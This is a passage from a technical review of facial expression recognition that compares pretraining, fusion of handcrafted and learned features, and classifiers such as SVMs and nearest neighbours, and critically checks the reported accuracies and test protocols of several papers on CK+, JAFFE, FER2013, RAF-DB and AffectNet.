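In *Local Learning with Deep and Handcrafted Features for Facial Expression Recognition*, Georgescu, Ionescu and Popescu (2018) fine-tuned VGG-Face, a 16-layer network trained to recognise people. They kept its convolutional layers fixed and trained only the fully connected layers after them. On FER2013, accuracy was 65.8% with a support vector machine on the original features and 72.1% after fine-tuning. On AffectNet with eight expressions, it rose from 50.1% to 58.9%. Because the convolutional layers did not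 change, they must already have held information about expressions that the later layers, when trained for identity, had largely discarded.

Networks trained from random weights can be much less accurate than pretrained ones. *Landmark Guidance Independent Spatio-channel Attention and Complementary Context Information* (2020) compares three versions of ResNet-50, a deeper network than ResNet-18. On RAF-DB, average accuracy was 51.0% from random weights, 73.9% after pretraining on ImageNet, a collection of photographs of objects and animals, and 76.3% after pretraining on faces. On AffectNet, the ImageNet version was slightly more accurate than the face version (57.7% against 56.3%).

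It is less clear which images to use for pretraining than whether to pretrain. *Learning Grimaces by Watching TV* (2016) reports that pretraining on ImageNet instead of faces lowers accuracy by 3–4%, but its ResNet-50 results on the final FER2013 test set differ by only 1.3 points. The better choice may depend on image resolution. In *Benchmarking Deep Facial Expression Recognition* (2023), a 16-layer network trained on 48-by-48-pixel RAF-DB images did best when it started from ImageNet weights, second best from random weights and worst from face-recognition weights, perhaps because the face network had learned to use details that such small images lack.

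Pretraining matters less when there are more labelled expressions. Ma, Sun and Li (2021), in *Facial Expression Recognition with Visual Transformers and Attentional Selective Fusion*, trained their model with and without pretraining. Pretraining raised its accuracy from 82.3% to 88.1% on RAF-DB, which has 12,271 training images, and from 58.8% to 61.6% on AffectNet, where they used 287,652. It helped a plain Transformer far more, raising its accuracy on RAF-DB from 47.6% to 85.1%.

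### Three places to join the features

Handcrafted features can enter at the start of the network, after it, or only once each part has made its own prediction.

| Where they meet | Path from the photograph to the label |
|---|---|
| Network input | Face → LBP or HOG map → network → softmax → label |
| Feature vector | (Face → network → learned vector) + (face → formula → handcrafted vector) → one long vector → classifier → label |
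| Predictions | (Face → network → probabilities) + (face → formula → classifier → probabilities) → average → label |

Abdulsattar and Hussain used the first arrangement, converting each CK+ photograph into an LBP or HOG image and training the network on the result. Accuracy was 95.93% with ordinary photographs, 96.75% with LBP and 97.56% with HOG. Those percentages correspond to 118, 119 and 120 correct out of 123 images, or twice those counts out of 246. HOG's gain over ordinary photographs is therefore two images in 123, which is less than one standard error. They held out a quarter of the images but don't say whether the same person could appear in both the training and held-out sets. They also call the same figures test accuracy in one place and validation accuracy in another.

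The LBP network made slightly more mistakes than the HOG network but had a much lower average loss, 0.12 compared with 0.72. These losses mean that the typical (geometric mean) probability assigned to the correct label was about 0.89 with LBP and 0.49 with HOG.

LBP maps are an awkward input for a convolutional network because their codes only name patterns, but a convolution multiplies them by weights as if they were amounts of brightness. Ma and colleagues compared adding the LBP map to the photograph's three colour channels with giving it a separate ResNet-18 and joining the two sets of features afterwards. With pretrained weights, joining later was better by 0.5 points on RAF-DB, 1.3 on FER+ and 1.1 on AffectNet. They label the better results "attentional selective fusion" in one table, but two other tables list the same figures for the model without it, so these results probably came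 from simply adding the two sets of features.

Joining vectors end to end, or concatenation, is the most common way to build a hybrid. One can take the 4,096 numbers from the last hidden layer of VGG-Face, append a HOG vector, and train a classifier on the result. If softmax comes directly after the join, each score splits into two parts, one for the learned vector $d$ and one for the handcrafted vector $h$:

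$$z_k=w_k\cdot d+u_k\cdot h+b_k$$

The two kinds of feature then contribute separately. To learn a rule such as "an open mouth means surprise only if the eyebrows are raised", where $h$ describes the mouth and $d$ describes the eyebrows, the classifier needs a hidden layer or some other non-linear step after the features are joined.

Multiplying the vectors element by element is another way to make them interact. *HadaSmileNet* (2025) does this to tell genuine smiles from posed ones in video, and reports that multiplication performed best of 15 fusion methods, including more elaborate ones based on attention. The vectors must be the same length, so an extra layer usually has to resize at least one of them first.

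The third arrangement trains two complete classifiers and combines their outputs. Suppose the network gives happy 0.50 and surprised 0.45, while a classifier using mouth angles gives 0.20 and 0.70. The averages are 0.35 and 0.575, so the label changes from happy to surprised. If the landmark detector fails, the system can use the network alone, which is much harder with a joined vector. However, it can't learn rules that combine a detail from one set of features with a detail from the other. Georgescu and colleagues cite a 2017 system by Kaya, Gürpınar and Salah that fused scores in this way to recognize emotion in video.

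### Why the vectors need scaling and compression

A classifier that relies on distances would give different results depending on the unit used for angles. In the earlier example, opening the mouth changed the angle at its corner from 53.1° to 73.7°, a squared difference of 424. A HOG vector with 20 normalised blocks can contribute at most 40 to the squared distance between two faces, so this one angle would outweigh all 480 HOG numbers. In radians, the squared difference is only 0.13, so the angle would have almost no effect.

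Neural networks have a related problem, because the correction to a weight is proportional to the input it multiplies. An input of 60 produces corrections 60 times as large as an input of 1. The usual remedy is to subtract each feature's average over the training images and divide by its standard deviation.

When feature vectors are joined, the one with more entries has more influence on the distance between faces, even if every value is scaled to the same variance. With 480 HOG values and 17 angles, the HOG values account for 97% of the average squared distance. Georgescu and colleagues dealt with this by scaling each vector to unit norm. Their handcrafted vector was a bag of visual words that recorded only whether each word was present in each region of four grids, which had from one to sixteen regions. The stated vocabularies imply that this vector had 300,000 entries. After scaling, the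 similarity of two faces is the sum of one cosine for each vector, so these 300,000 entries together carry no more weight than the 4,096 from VGG-Face.

Principal component analysis (PCA) shortens a vector. It subtracts the average face vector $\bar x$, measures how the features vary together, and finds the directions with the most variation:

$$C=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\bar x)(x_i-\bar x)^{\mathsf T},\qquad \eta_m=\frac{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_m}{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_n}$$

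Here $\lambda_1$ is the variance along the most variable direction, $\lambda_2$ is the variance along the next, and $\eta_m$ is the share of the total variance that the first $m$ directions preserve. If the variances are 6, 3, 0.5 and 0.5, keeping the first two directions preserves 90% of the variance with two numbers instead of four. Neighbouring HOG blocks share cells, so their values are largely redundant and compress well.

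It matters whether features are compressed before or after they are joined. Cha and Kwon apply PCA to HOG alone, keeping 90% of the variance, and leave the 17 angles intact. *Facial Emotion Recognition Using a Novel Fusion of Convolutional Neural Network* (Zhu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) joins a variant of LBP to the 64-unit second fully connected layer of its network, then compresses the combined features. Compressing after joining can discard most of a short vector if its values vary little, even if they are useful. In both cases, PCA does not use the expression labels, and the largest variation among faces may come from differences in identity.

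A network can also learn the compression. *A Hybrid Vision Transformer and EfficientNet-B3 Framework for Facial Expression Recognition* (Karamizadeh, Shojae Chaeikar and Zamani, 2026) converts the outputs of a Transformer and a convolutional network to 512 numbers each before merging them. Training adjusts this conversion to suit the labels, but the conversion adds more weights to fit.

### Cha and Kwon's hybrid

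Cha and Kwon published the most thorough recent test of concatenation in July 2026. Their system reduces each face to 64 by 64 grey pixels and passes it to one of three backbones. LeNet-5 is a small network developed in the 1990s and used to read handwritten digits. ResNet-18 is the deeper network described above, and MobileNetV2 saves computation by splitting each convolution into cheaper steps. The system scales the 17 angles and the compressed HOG vector, appends them to the network's features, and sends the result through fully connected layers to softmax.

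Cha and Kwon generated extra faces to enlarge the small training sets and balance their classes, using an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. They fitted the autoencoder, the scaling and PCA on training images only. For the three lab datasets, they tested on each fifth of the images in turn. For JAFFE and KDEF, they also tested on each person in turn, leaving that person out of training. RAF-DB and AffectNet have official splits.

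The table gives accuracy in per cent. Arrows lead from the network alone to the version with both angles and HOG.

| Test | LeNet-5 alone | With angles | With HOG | With both | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CK+, fifths | 65.5 | 74.9 | 75.8 | 82.3 | 61.8 → 81.3 | 73.1 → 74.0 |
| KDEF, fifths | 70.2 | 79.6 | 82.1 | 84.3 | 71.0 → 82.1 | 78.2 → 81.2 |
| JAFFE, fifths | 68.3 | 74.8 | 75.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 → 76.2 | 67.3 → 72.2 |
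| KDEF, new people | 66.6 | 78.5 | 78.1 | 80.2 | 60.1 → 77.0 | 78.0 → 79.5 |
| JAFFE, new people | 65.2 | 76.8 | 74.0 | 81.0 | 65.1 → 73.2 | 75.6 → 76.2 |
| RAF-DB | 70.6 | 72.5 | 71.9 | 74.2 | 65.8 → 69.6 | 67.5 → 73.1 |
| AffectNet | 44.6 | 50.4 | 47.9 | 52.5 | 48.3 → 53.6 | 46.3 → 50.6 |

The full hybrid, which adds both angles and HOG to the network, beat the network alone in all 21 comparisons. For LeNet-5 on CK+, adding angles raised accuracy by 9.4 points, adding HOG raised it by 10.3, and adding both raised it by 16.8, so the two supplied largely different information. On JAFFE split into fifths, adding only HOG did almost as well as adding both.

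MobileNetV2 gained less than LeNet-5 everywhere except on RAF-DB, where it gained 5.6 points and LeNet-5 gained 3.6. Handcrafted features sometimes lowered its accuracy. Adding only the angles reduced it from 73.1% to 71.3% on CK+, and adding either kind of feature by itself lowered it by about four points when tested on new people in JAFFE. In that last test, the full hybrid beat MobileNetV2 alone by 0.6 points, or about one photograph out of 183.

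On JAFFE, 7 of Cha and Kwon's 12 accuracy figures rose when they tested new people, although they write that performance decreased for all methods. The LeNet-5 hybrid's accuracy, for example, rose from 75.8% to 81.0%. On KDEF, all 12 figures fell, as expected. The rise on JAFFE is probably mostly chance. The dataset has only ten people, and the LeNet-5 hybrid's accuracy varied between them with a standard deviation of 17 points, so the standard error of its average is about 5 points. Testing one person at a time also leaves slightly more images for training, which may explain some of the rise.

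Macro-F1 fell in all 12 cases on JAFFE, but some of those values cannot be right. Macro-F1 cannot exceed the average of macro-precision and macro-recall. For the ResNet-18 hybrid on CK+, Cha and Kwon report a precision of 0.753 and a recall of 0.637, which average 0.695, but a macro-F1 of 0.805.

Each expression in KDEF has the same number of photographs, so accuracy must equal average recall. The two match for LeNet-5 and MobileNetV2, but for ResNet-18 with angles, tested on new people, the reported recall is 71.8% and the reported accuracy is 61.8%. At least some of the ResNet-18 figures must be wrong, so the large improvements reported for that network deserve little weight.

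Cha and Kwon's baseline accuracies also differ between tables. In their comparison with existing methods, plain ResNet-18 reaches 70.0% on CK+, compared with 61.8% elsewhere in the paper. Using the higher figure would cut the hybrid's gain from 19.5 points to 11.3. On JAFFE, plain LeNet-5 falls from 68.3% in the test of individual features to 49.2% in the comparison. Differences in training, such as whether the extra generated faces were included, could explain these changes. If so, training choices can matter more than the handcrafted features.

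### What the gains are evidence for

Cha and Kwon conclude that their features complement those of convolutional networks and that their method generalises from laboratory photographs to real-world ones. The LeNet-5 results, which pass the KDEF check, are good evidence that angles and HOG help a small network on small datasets. The paper does not include the experiments needed to support the broader conclusions.

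All the networks are weak by current standards. ResNet-18 alone reached 65.8% on RAF-DB. Ma and colleagues got 86.4% from the same type of network, which was pretrained on a large collection of celebrity photographs and used colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. The difference of about 20 points is more than five times what angles and HOG added to Cha and Kwon's version. POSTER++, an open-source model discussed in *Faces or Models?*, has a reported accuracy of 92.21% on RAF-DB, 18 points above the best hybrid in the table.

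The comparison favours Cha and Kwon because they left out neutral faces, arguing that these show little deformation for their features to measure. That is also a reason to expect the features to work poorly on neutral faces, which make up 680 of the 3,068 RAF-DB test images and are common in ordinary video. Always answering "happy" would be correct for 49.6% of the remaining 2,388 images. The LeNet-5 hybrid's recall, averaged over the six expressions, was 59%.

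The seven-class AffectNet task normally covers neutral and the six basic expressions. Cha and Kwon dropped neutral and kept contempt, so their 52.5% and the 67.49% reported for POSTER++ come from different tasks. They probably also used a smaller version of the dataset, because training LeNet-5 took 96 seconds on AffectNet and 95 on RAF-DB, although the full AffectNet training set is many times larger. Accuracy and average recall differ on their test set, so it cannot be the balanced validation set that most researchers use, where the two would be equal.

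Cha and Kwon retrained the system for each dataset and tested it on images from the same dataset. The method worked on several datasets when trained on labelled images from each. They did not train a model on one dataset and test it on another, so their experiments did not measure generalisation across datasets.

Even the network-only baseline may be a little unfair. Dlib's landmark detector learned to locate mouths and eyebrows from thousands of hand-annotated faces. The hybrid benefits from that extra training data and from a HOG crop that follows the mouth, while LeNet-5 gets only a roughly cropped face. Part of the gain may therefore come from better localisation. Training a network on faces aligned with the same landmarks would help separate this effect from that of the handcrafted features.

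Handcrafted features may still suit someone with a few hundred images and a cheap processor, even if another model reaches 92% accuracy. The training times on CK+ support this. The LeNet-5 hybrid took 20 seconds to train and reached 82.3%, while the ResNet-18 hybrid took 688 seconds and reached 81.3%. The LeNet-5 hybrid also beat a pretrained VGG-19, a much larger network, on all five datasets.

Handcrafted features are less certain to save time when the system is in use. Cha and Kwon report that a prediction takes less than 0.1 milliseconds per lab photograph and that handcrafted features add about 0.02 milliseconds. Dlib's landmark predictor alone usually needs around a millisecond, so their timing almost certainly starts after landmark detection. If a system already detects landmarks, computing the angles adds almost no time. *Deep Learning-Based Real-Time Sequential Facial Expression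 Analysis Using Geometric Features* (2025) describes a real-time system of this kind, which tracks 478 landmarks and represents an expression with five key frames, from neutral to peak.

Cha and Kwon list pretrained networks as a separate category, which suggests that their MobileNetV2 started from random weights. Pretraining also requires little computation from the user, since someone else has already done it, and it doesn't add to the running time. For a phone or a small camera, it would be more useful to compare a well-pretrained MobileNetV2 with and without the angles.

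### Handcrafted features on stronger backbones

Ma and colleagues come closest to measuring what a handcrafted feature adds to a well-pretrained network on everyday photographs. Adding LBP features to ResNet-18 raised accuracy by 0.16 percentage points on RAF-DB, 0.47 on FER+ and 0.20 on AffectNet. They trained each version three times, and accuracy on RAF-DB varied between runs by more than the 0.16-point gain, which amounts to about five test images.

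A better way of combining the features helped more. Their fusion module computes a value $A$ between 0 and 2 for each position and feature, then weights the two sources with the function $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$:

$$X=\sigma(A)\,X_{\text{LBP}}+\sigma(1-A)\,X_{\text{photo}}$$

With this module, the total gain over the plain network was 0.8 points on RAF-DB, 0.9 on FER+ and 1.4 on AffectNet. The formula as printed keeps the LBP weight at 0.5 or above, so the module cannot switch LBP off where it is useless. The hybrid also uses a separate ResNet-18 for the LBP image. Ma and colleagues did not test a version in which both networks receive the ordinary photograph, so some of the gain may come from having a second network rather than from LBP.

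Handcrafted features are easier to justify when they measure something the backbone handles badly. The features in *HadaSmileNet* describe how long a smile takes to develop and how the face moves during it. They improved several Transformers, and the durations helped most. LBP, by contrast, is calculated from the pixels the network already receives, so it adds no new information, though it can make a pattern easier to learn from few examples.

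Many recent models still use facial geometry, though often without hand-written formulas. POSTER++ uses an attention mechanism to relate appearance features from one network to landmark features from another, MobileFaceNet. *LaCoVL-FER* (2026) combines the same two types of network with CLIP's image and text encoders. Such models are evidence that developers still find landmarks worth including, but they provide little evidence about the value of angles or HOG, since networks compute the geometric features too.

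*A Privacy-Aware Deep Learning Benchmark for Facial Emotion Recognition* (2026) compares two kinds of geometric input, landmark positions and blendshapes. Blendshapes are coefficients that describe movements such as a raised brow or an open jaw. They carried most of the information, and adding landmarks improved the results further. Describing facial movements thus helped more than using raw coordinates, which fits the idea behind Cha and Kwon's angles, although software with learned components estimates the blendshapes.

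Other recent hybrids combine only learned features. Karamizadeh and colleagues report 94.4% on FER+ from two learned sets of features. Their result gives no reason to think that texture histograms are necessary for high accuracy, though adding them might still help.

*Beyond Accuracy*, a 2026 study of glaucoma screening from eye images, tests whether adding handcrafted features to learned ones improves results. It keeps the feature selection and classifier fixed and compares features from a convolutional network alone, with HOG, with LBP, and with both. It repeats every test five times on each of four datasets, within and across datasets. HOG and LBP improved the results in both settings. Eye scans differ too much from faces for the numbers to carry over, but the same kind of experiment would answer the question for faces. The result is also a reason not to dismiss handcrafted features based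 on within-dataset tests alone, because a feature that adds half a point on images from a familiar dataset could add more or less on images from a new one.

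## The classifier placed on top of the features

Cha and Kwon trained their final layers together with the rest of the network. Many other researchers remove the last layer of a trained network, use the previous layer's output as a fixed description of each face, and train a separate classifier on it. *Deep Learning-Based Facial Expression Recognition for the Elderly* (2025), a systematic review, found that support vector machines (SVMs) were a frequent choice. In *HSEmotion Team at ABAW-10 Competition* (2026), a contest team still uses this approach, training a small neural network on the output of a pretrained expression network.

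### Why researchers replace the last layer

One reason to train only a linear classifier is that it has far fewer weights to fit. Sorting 4,096 numbers into seven expressions takes 7 × 4,097 = 28,679 weights, while a 16-layer VGG network has about 134 million. An ordinary processor can fit the classifier quickly, and a few hundred faces are much closer to enough training data for it than for the full network.

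A separate classifier can also take inputs that the network never produced, such as landmark angles or a summary of a whole video. Savchenko (2021), in *Facial expression and attributes recognition based on multi-task learning*, extracted 1,280 numbers from every frame of a clip. He joined their mean, maximum, minimum and standard deviation across the frames into 5,120 numbers, whatever the clip's length, and trained a linear SVM or a random forest on them.

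SVMs are also attractive because, as *Efficient Gender Classification Using a Deep LDA-Pruned Net* (2017) points out, kernels let them separate classes that no flat boundary can.

Fine-tuning the network often helps more than changing the classifier, because a new classifier can't restore information that the features lack. In Savchenko's tests on eight-class AffectNet, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 49.2% to 61.3%.

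### Support vector machines

A linear SVM for happiness gives each feature vector $x$ a score $w\cdot x+b$, which should be positive for happy faces and negative for all others. With $t_n=+1$ for happy training faces and $-1$ for the rest, training minimises

$$\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2+C\sum_n\max\big(0,\;1-t_n(w\cdot x_n+b)\big)$$

The margin is the gap between the boundaries where the score is +1 and −1. Its width is $2/\lVert w\rVert$, so minimising the first term widens it. The second term penalises faces inside the margin or on the wrong side. For a happy face, the penalty is zero at a score of 1.3, $0.6C$ at 0.4, and $1.5C$ at −0.5. A large $C$ makes the boundary fit nearly every training face, including mislabelled ones, while a small $C$ allows more errors in return for a wider margin.

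An SVM separates only two classes. For seven expressions, researchers usually train seven SVMs, each separating one expression from all the others, and choose the label with the highest score. This one-versus-all scheme makes rare expressions harder to learn. On FER2013, the SVM for disgust is trained on about 65 other faces for every disgusted one. Giving errors on rare expressions a larger $C$ compensates for this imbalance.

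A kernel SVM replaces the dot product with another measure of similarity. The usual choice is the radial basis function

$$K(x,x')=e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}$$

where $\gamma$ sets the width of the kernel. If two faces are a squared distance of 0.5 apart, their similarity is 0.61 with $\gamma=1$ but below $10^{-21}$ with $\gamma=100$. In the second case each training face affects only near-copies of itself, and the SVM memorises the training set. With a very small $\gamma$, the boundary is almost flat.

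A linear SVM is flexible enough when there are few images and many features, so a kernel is seldom needed. If 327 faces are each described by 4,096 numbers, a flat boundary can separate them under any labelling, even a random one, as long as no face's vector is an exact linear combination of the others. Perfect training accuracy is therefore no evidence that the classifier will work on new faces. Kernels also require much more computation on large datasets because they compare images in pairs, and the 28,709 training faces of FER2013 form 412 million pairs.

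A softmax layer is a linear classifier too. *Deep Learning using Linear Support Vector Machines* (Tang, 2013) isolated the effect of the training objective by comparing the same network with either softmax or one-versus-all SVMs on top. Tang also used the SVM's errors to adjust the filters, which is impossible if the network is frozen first. In eight-fold cross-validation on FER2013, accuracy was 67.6% with softmax and 68.9% with SVMs. On the final test set it was 70.1% and 71.2%, a difference of about 39 faces, and the SVM version won the 2013 contest. On the contest's other held-out set, the SVM version led by only 0.1 points.

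### Nearest neighbours, and a face on which the methods disagree

The k-nearest-neighbours method has no weights to fit. It finds the $k$ training faces closest to a new face and returns their most common label. Suppose six training faces have two measurements each, mouth opening and jaw width, on scales from 0 to 10. The new face has a mouth opening of 3.2 and a jaw width of 4.4.

| Training face | Expression | Mouth opening | Jaw width | Distance to the new face |
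|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Happy | 2 | 4 | 1.26 |
| B | Happy | 2 | 5 | 1.34 |
| C | Happy | 1 | 4 | 2.24 |
| D | Surprised | 6 | 5 | 2.86 |
| E | Surprised | 4 | 1 | 3.49 |
| F | Surprised | 4 | 8 | 3.69 |

The three nearest faces are all happy, so the vote is "happy". A linear SVM with $C=1$ places its boundary midway between the groups, at a mouth opening of 3. The score is the mouth opening minus 3, which is 0.2 for the new face, so the SVM labels it "surprised".

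If jaw width is just a trait of the person, the SVM is right. The happy faces are closest only because those people have jaws of similar width. Dividing all the jaw widths by ten would change the nearest-neighbor vote to two to one for "surprised" without moving the SVM's boundary.

Real features have the same problem on a larger scale, because every irrelevant number adds to the distance. Savchenko argues that in features made for face recognition, two expressions of one person lie closer together than the same expression on two people. The nearest neighbour of a smiling woman may then be the same woman frowning. A nearest-neighbour classifier can work with very few images if the features respond mainly to expression, but if they carry a lot of information about who the person is, extra numbers hurt more than they help.

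### Random forests and boosted trees

A decision tree classifies a face by comparing one feature at a time with a threshold, for example whether a mouth angle exceeds 65°. A random forest combines hundreds of trees, each trained on a random resample of the images with only some of the features available at each split, and predicts the expression that most trees choose. The splits depend only on the order of each feature's values, so angles in degrees and HOG values need no rescaling.

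Decision trees work better with a few informative features than with thousands of weak ones. A tree grown on 300 images can make at most 299 splits, so it can use at most 299 of 5,120 features. In a network's output, evidence for an expression is often spread thinly over many correlated features. A linear classifier can combine them all in a weighted sum, while a tree has to approximate that sum through a series of splits. Averaging many trees reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

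Boosting trains trees one after another, each to correct the errors left by those before it. *FERA 2017* (2017), which introduces a contest on recognising action units, says that boosting selects useful features automatically and is in some cases less prone to overfitting than SVMs or neural networks. With a few hundred faces, however, later trees can begin to correct for mislabelled images, so researchers need separate validation data to decide when to stop. SVMs and boosting are both still used. *OpenAHBU* reports that the free toolkit Py-Feat detects action units from HOG features with an SVM or XGBoost, a popular boosting program, but calls the toolkit's SVMs outdated.

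### Local learning from 2013 to 2018

Ionescu, Popescu and Grozea came fourth in the 2013 contest with handcrafted features. They trained a new SVM for each test face, an approach called local learning, instead of using one SVM for all faces. Most groups then moved to neural networks, though Connie and colleagues reached 73.4% accuracy on FER2013 in 2017 by combining a network with handcrafted SIFT features. In 2018 Ionescu and Popescu, with Mariana-Iuliana Georgescu, applied local learning to a mixture of handcrafted and learned features.

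Georgescu and colleagues joined their bag of visual words to four sets of learned features. Two came from VGG-Face, before and after fine-tuning. The others came from VGG-f, a fine-tuned eight-layer network, and VGG-13, a network trained from random weights. For each test face, the method then works as follows:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between the joined vector of the test face and that of every training face.
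2. Keep the 200 most similar training faces.
3. Train one-versus-all linear SVMs on those 200 faces, with $C=100$.
4. Label the test face with the highest-scoring SVM, then discard the SVMs.

Each face gets its own flat boundary, and together these boundaries can follow a curved border between expressions. This could help with anger, which includes both shouting faces and faces with pressed lips. But a small neighbourhood can mislead. In the toy example, an SVM trained on the five nearest faces leaves out face F, so jaw width now looks informative. The boundary tilts, and the label becomes "happy", as in the vote.

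On one processor thread, labelling the 3,589 FER2013 test faces took 40.28 seconds with local SVMs (11.2 milliseconds per face) and 23.93 seconds with a single global SVM (6.7 milliseconds per face). These times cannot include running the networks, since Savchenko measured 225 milliseconds per image for one 16-layer VGG network on a laptop. The extra time for local SVMs is therefore a small part of the total, but they also need more memory. A global SVM stores seven weight vectors, while the local version must keep the features of every training face. One set of 4,096 features for all 28,709 faces takes about 470 megabytes at 32-bit precision.

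The table gives accuracy in per cent when the training set included mirrored copies of the images.

| Test | Visual words alone | Best single network | All features, global SVM | All features, local SVMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FER2013 | 66.23 | 72.11 | 73.25 | 75.42 |
| FER+ | 80.65 | 86.01 | 86.96 | 87.25 |
| AffectNet, 8 classes | 48.30 | 58.93 | 59.30 | 59.58 |
| AffectNet, 7 classes | 52.29 | 62.66 | 62.91 | 63.31 |

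Georgescu and colleagues chose $C$ and the number of neighbours on the validation sets of FER2013 and FER+, then reused them on AffectNet, so these settings did not come from the test results. The headline figures do involve a smaller choice based on test results, because they are the better of two results, from training with and without mirrored images. The best FER+ result, 87.76%, came from training without them.

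Local learning has a convincing advantage over the global SVM on FER2013, with 78 more faces classified correctly. Even if exactly one of the two classifiers were right on 1,000 faces, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about $\sqrt{1000}\approx 32$. On seven-class AffectNet, the gain is only 14 faces out of 3,500, and the global SVM was slightly ahead without mirrored images.

Local learning was also more accurate than a plain vote among the same 200 neighbours, which reached 70.33% on FER2013. The comparison slightly disadvantages the vote, because 200 was the best number of neighbours for the SVM. FER2013 has only slightly more than 400 disgusted faces for training, so a vote among 200 neighbours can rarely choose disgust.

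How much the handcrafted features contribute is unknown. Georgescu and colleagues conclude that combining deep and handcrafted features is necessary, but they compared the full mixture only with each part alone, and did not test the four networks together without the handcrafted visual words. With a global SVM, the full mixture beats the best single network by 1.14 points on FER2013 and by 0.25 to 0.95 points on the other tests. Combining several networks could account for all of that gain. *Facial Expression Recognition Using Residual Masking Network* (2026), which describes a method from about 2020, reports 74.14% on FER2013 for one network and 76.82% for the same network averaged with six others.

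### Where the three benchmarks stand now

*LaCoVL-FER* has reached 91.79% on FER+, four points above Georgescu and colleagues' result. On seven-class AffectNet, QWTR reached 68.37%, five points above their result. *MotivNet* (2025) lists 72.93% on AffectNet for another model, ResEmoteNet.

Accuracy on FER2013 has improved less. In the survey by Georgiou and colleagues, the highest accuracy on the official test set is 74.09%, from 2019, which is below the 75.42% from local learning. FLEPNet reached 80.72%, but in ten-fold cross-validation instead of on the official test set. *MotivNet* also lists 82.47% for EfficientFER, without describing how its developers tested it. The survey's table has no FER2013 results from after 2022, so progress has been slow partly because researchers lost interest in the dataset.

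Wrong labels also make a high FER2013 score harder to interpret. Tang cites a rough estimate that humans score only 65% to 68% on the dataset, and he blames wrong labels and corrupted images. With the same kind of SVM, Georgescu and colleagues' visual words were 14 points more accurate on FER+ than on FER2013, a difference more than six times the gain from local learning. FER+ also leaves out images without faces and adds contempt, so the tests are not identical, but better labels probably explain much of the difference.

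### The same features with different classifiers

Studies that change only the classifier give the most direct evidence about its importance. The table gives accuracy in per cent from three such studies. *FERDCNN* (Rashad, 2024) and *Enhanced Emotion Recognition Through Hybrid Deep Learning and SVM Integration* (Türkeş and Aydın, 2025) used features from pretrained networks. *Unimodal and Multimodal Static Facial Expression Recognition for Virtual Reality Users* (Ortmann, Wang and Putzar, 2024) used 63 measurements of facial movement from a virtual reality headset.

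| Features and test | SVM | Logistic regression | Random forest or bagged trees | Boosted trees | Nearest neighbours | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, apparently JAFFE, average of ten runs | 95.1 | – | 76.2 | – | 85.8 | Rashad |
| ResNet-50, CK+ | 100.0 | 98.2 | 95.5 | 95.6 | – | Türkeş and Aydın |
| VGG16, CK+ | 99.1 | 99.5 | 98.4 | 98.5 | – | Türkeş and Aydın |
| Headset measurements, new people | 71.4 | 73.0 | 71.2 | 70.9 | – | Ortmann and colleagues |

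The differences between classifiers in Rashad's results look too large to be chance. Naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent, did worst, at 50.8%. Nearest neighbours ranged from 77.4% to 91.9% across the ten runs, a difference of nine of the 62 test faces. This range presumably comes from the random division into training and test images, since neither AlexNet's fixed weights nor the search for neighbours involves chance. The SVM's worst run, at 94.2%, beat the best nearest-neighbour run.

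However, the SVM's lowest and highest accuracies, 94.2% and 96.3%, do not correspond to whole numbers of faces out of 62, while nearly all the other accuracies do. The SVM figures may come from a different test set, which would make the comparison invalid. On CK+, Rashad reports 99.0% for AlexNet with an SVM, but the published table of errors shows 289 correct answers out of 295, or 98.0%.

Rashad tried five networks, four classifiers and three brightness settings, and mentions no validation data, so the winning combination was probably chosen by its accuracy on the test faces. On JAFFE, changing only the brightness setting moved the SVM's accuracy from 89.9% to 95.2%, a difference of about three faces.

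Türkeş and Aydın left every classifier at its default settings, but they chose ResNet-50 with an SVM as their proposed method after comparing the reported results of 18 combinations. With ResNet-50 features, the SVM classified 18 more of the 981 images correctly than logistic regression did. Each sequence supplied three frames, so this lead could come from as few as six sequences. With VGG16 features, logistic regression beat the SVM by four images.

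They also conclude that the hybrid outperforms networks trained end-to-end, but the percentages for the separate classifiers are consistent with a test on all 981 images, while those for the complete networks are consistent with a test on 295. The classifiers may have been cross-validated, since forests and boosted trees with default settings would normally score close to 100% on their own training images. Either way, the two groups were tested differently, so the results do not show that the SVM is better than end-to-end training.

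In the same study, the SVM and logistic regression both gave every face the same label when trained on features from a small convolutional network. They scored 25.4%, while boosted trees reached 59.9% on the same features. Badly scaled features may be the cause, because boosted trees split each feature at a threshold and so are unaffected by its scale. An SVM at its default settings can therefore fail on features that still contain usable information.

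Ortmann and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison. They searched up to 1,620 settings for each type of model from a standard software library and also tuned a small neural network, which reached 71.7%. They chose the settings on validation data, then tested the best version of each model on people who were not in the training data. The best and worst of the five classifiers differed by eight samples out of 378, or 2.1 points, which is slightly less than the standard error of a single accuracy. Every classifier's accuracy fell by 9 to 11 points from the validation set to the test set, several times the gap between the best and worst classifiers.

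The random forest and the small neural network were only half a point apart in overall accuracy, but they differed more on anger, the rarest expression in the training set with 66 examples. Of 54 angry test samples, the random forest recognised 17 and the neural network 26. Changing the features had a larger effect than changing the classifier. When Ortmann and colleagues added features from camera images of the same moments, accuracy rose to 80.4%.

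## How test protocols raise reported accuracy

Ortmann and colleagues tested their classifiers on people who were not in the training data. Many of the highest reported accuracies come from papers that do not state whether the people in the test set also appeared in the training set.

### Where the 99% figures come from

*Facial Emotion Recognition*, a review of 95 papers by Salve, Kumar and colleagues, reports that hybrids of a convolutional network and another classifier have reached 99.69% on CK+ and 99.53% on JAFFE. The abstract doesn't name the papers or tests behind these figures. They equal 326 correct out of 327 labelled sequences on CK+ and 212 correct out of 213 photographs on JAFFE. The CK+ figure matches a result in *Hybrid Approach for Facial Expression Recognition Using Convolutional Neural Networks and SVM* by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), which the review cites.

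One system compares every frame of a sequence with the first frame, which in CK+ shows a neutral face. A convolutional network classifies the expression from the motion of the pixels, and an SVM classifies it from how far and in which direction each facial landmark has moved. The system labels each frame using a fixed weighted sum of their probabilities, then takes a majority vote over the sequence. The network alone reached 90.5%, the SVM 94.8% and the combination 99.69%. Systems that classify single photographs have no neutral picture of the same person for comparison, so the 99.69% should not be ranked against their results.

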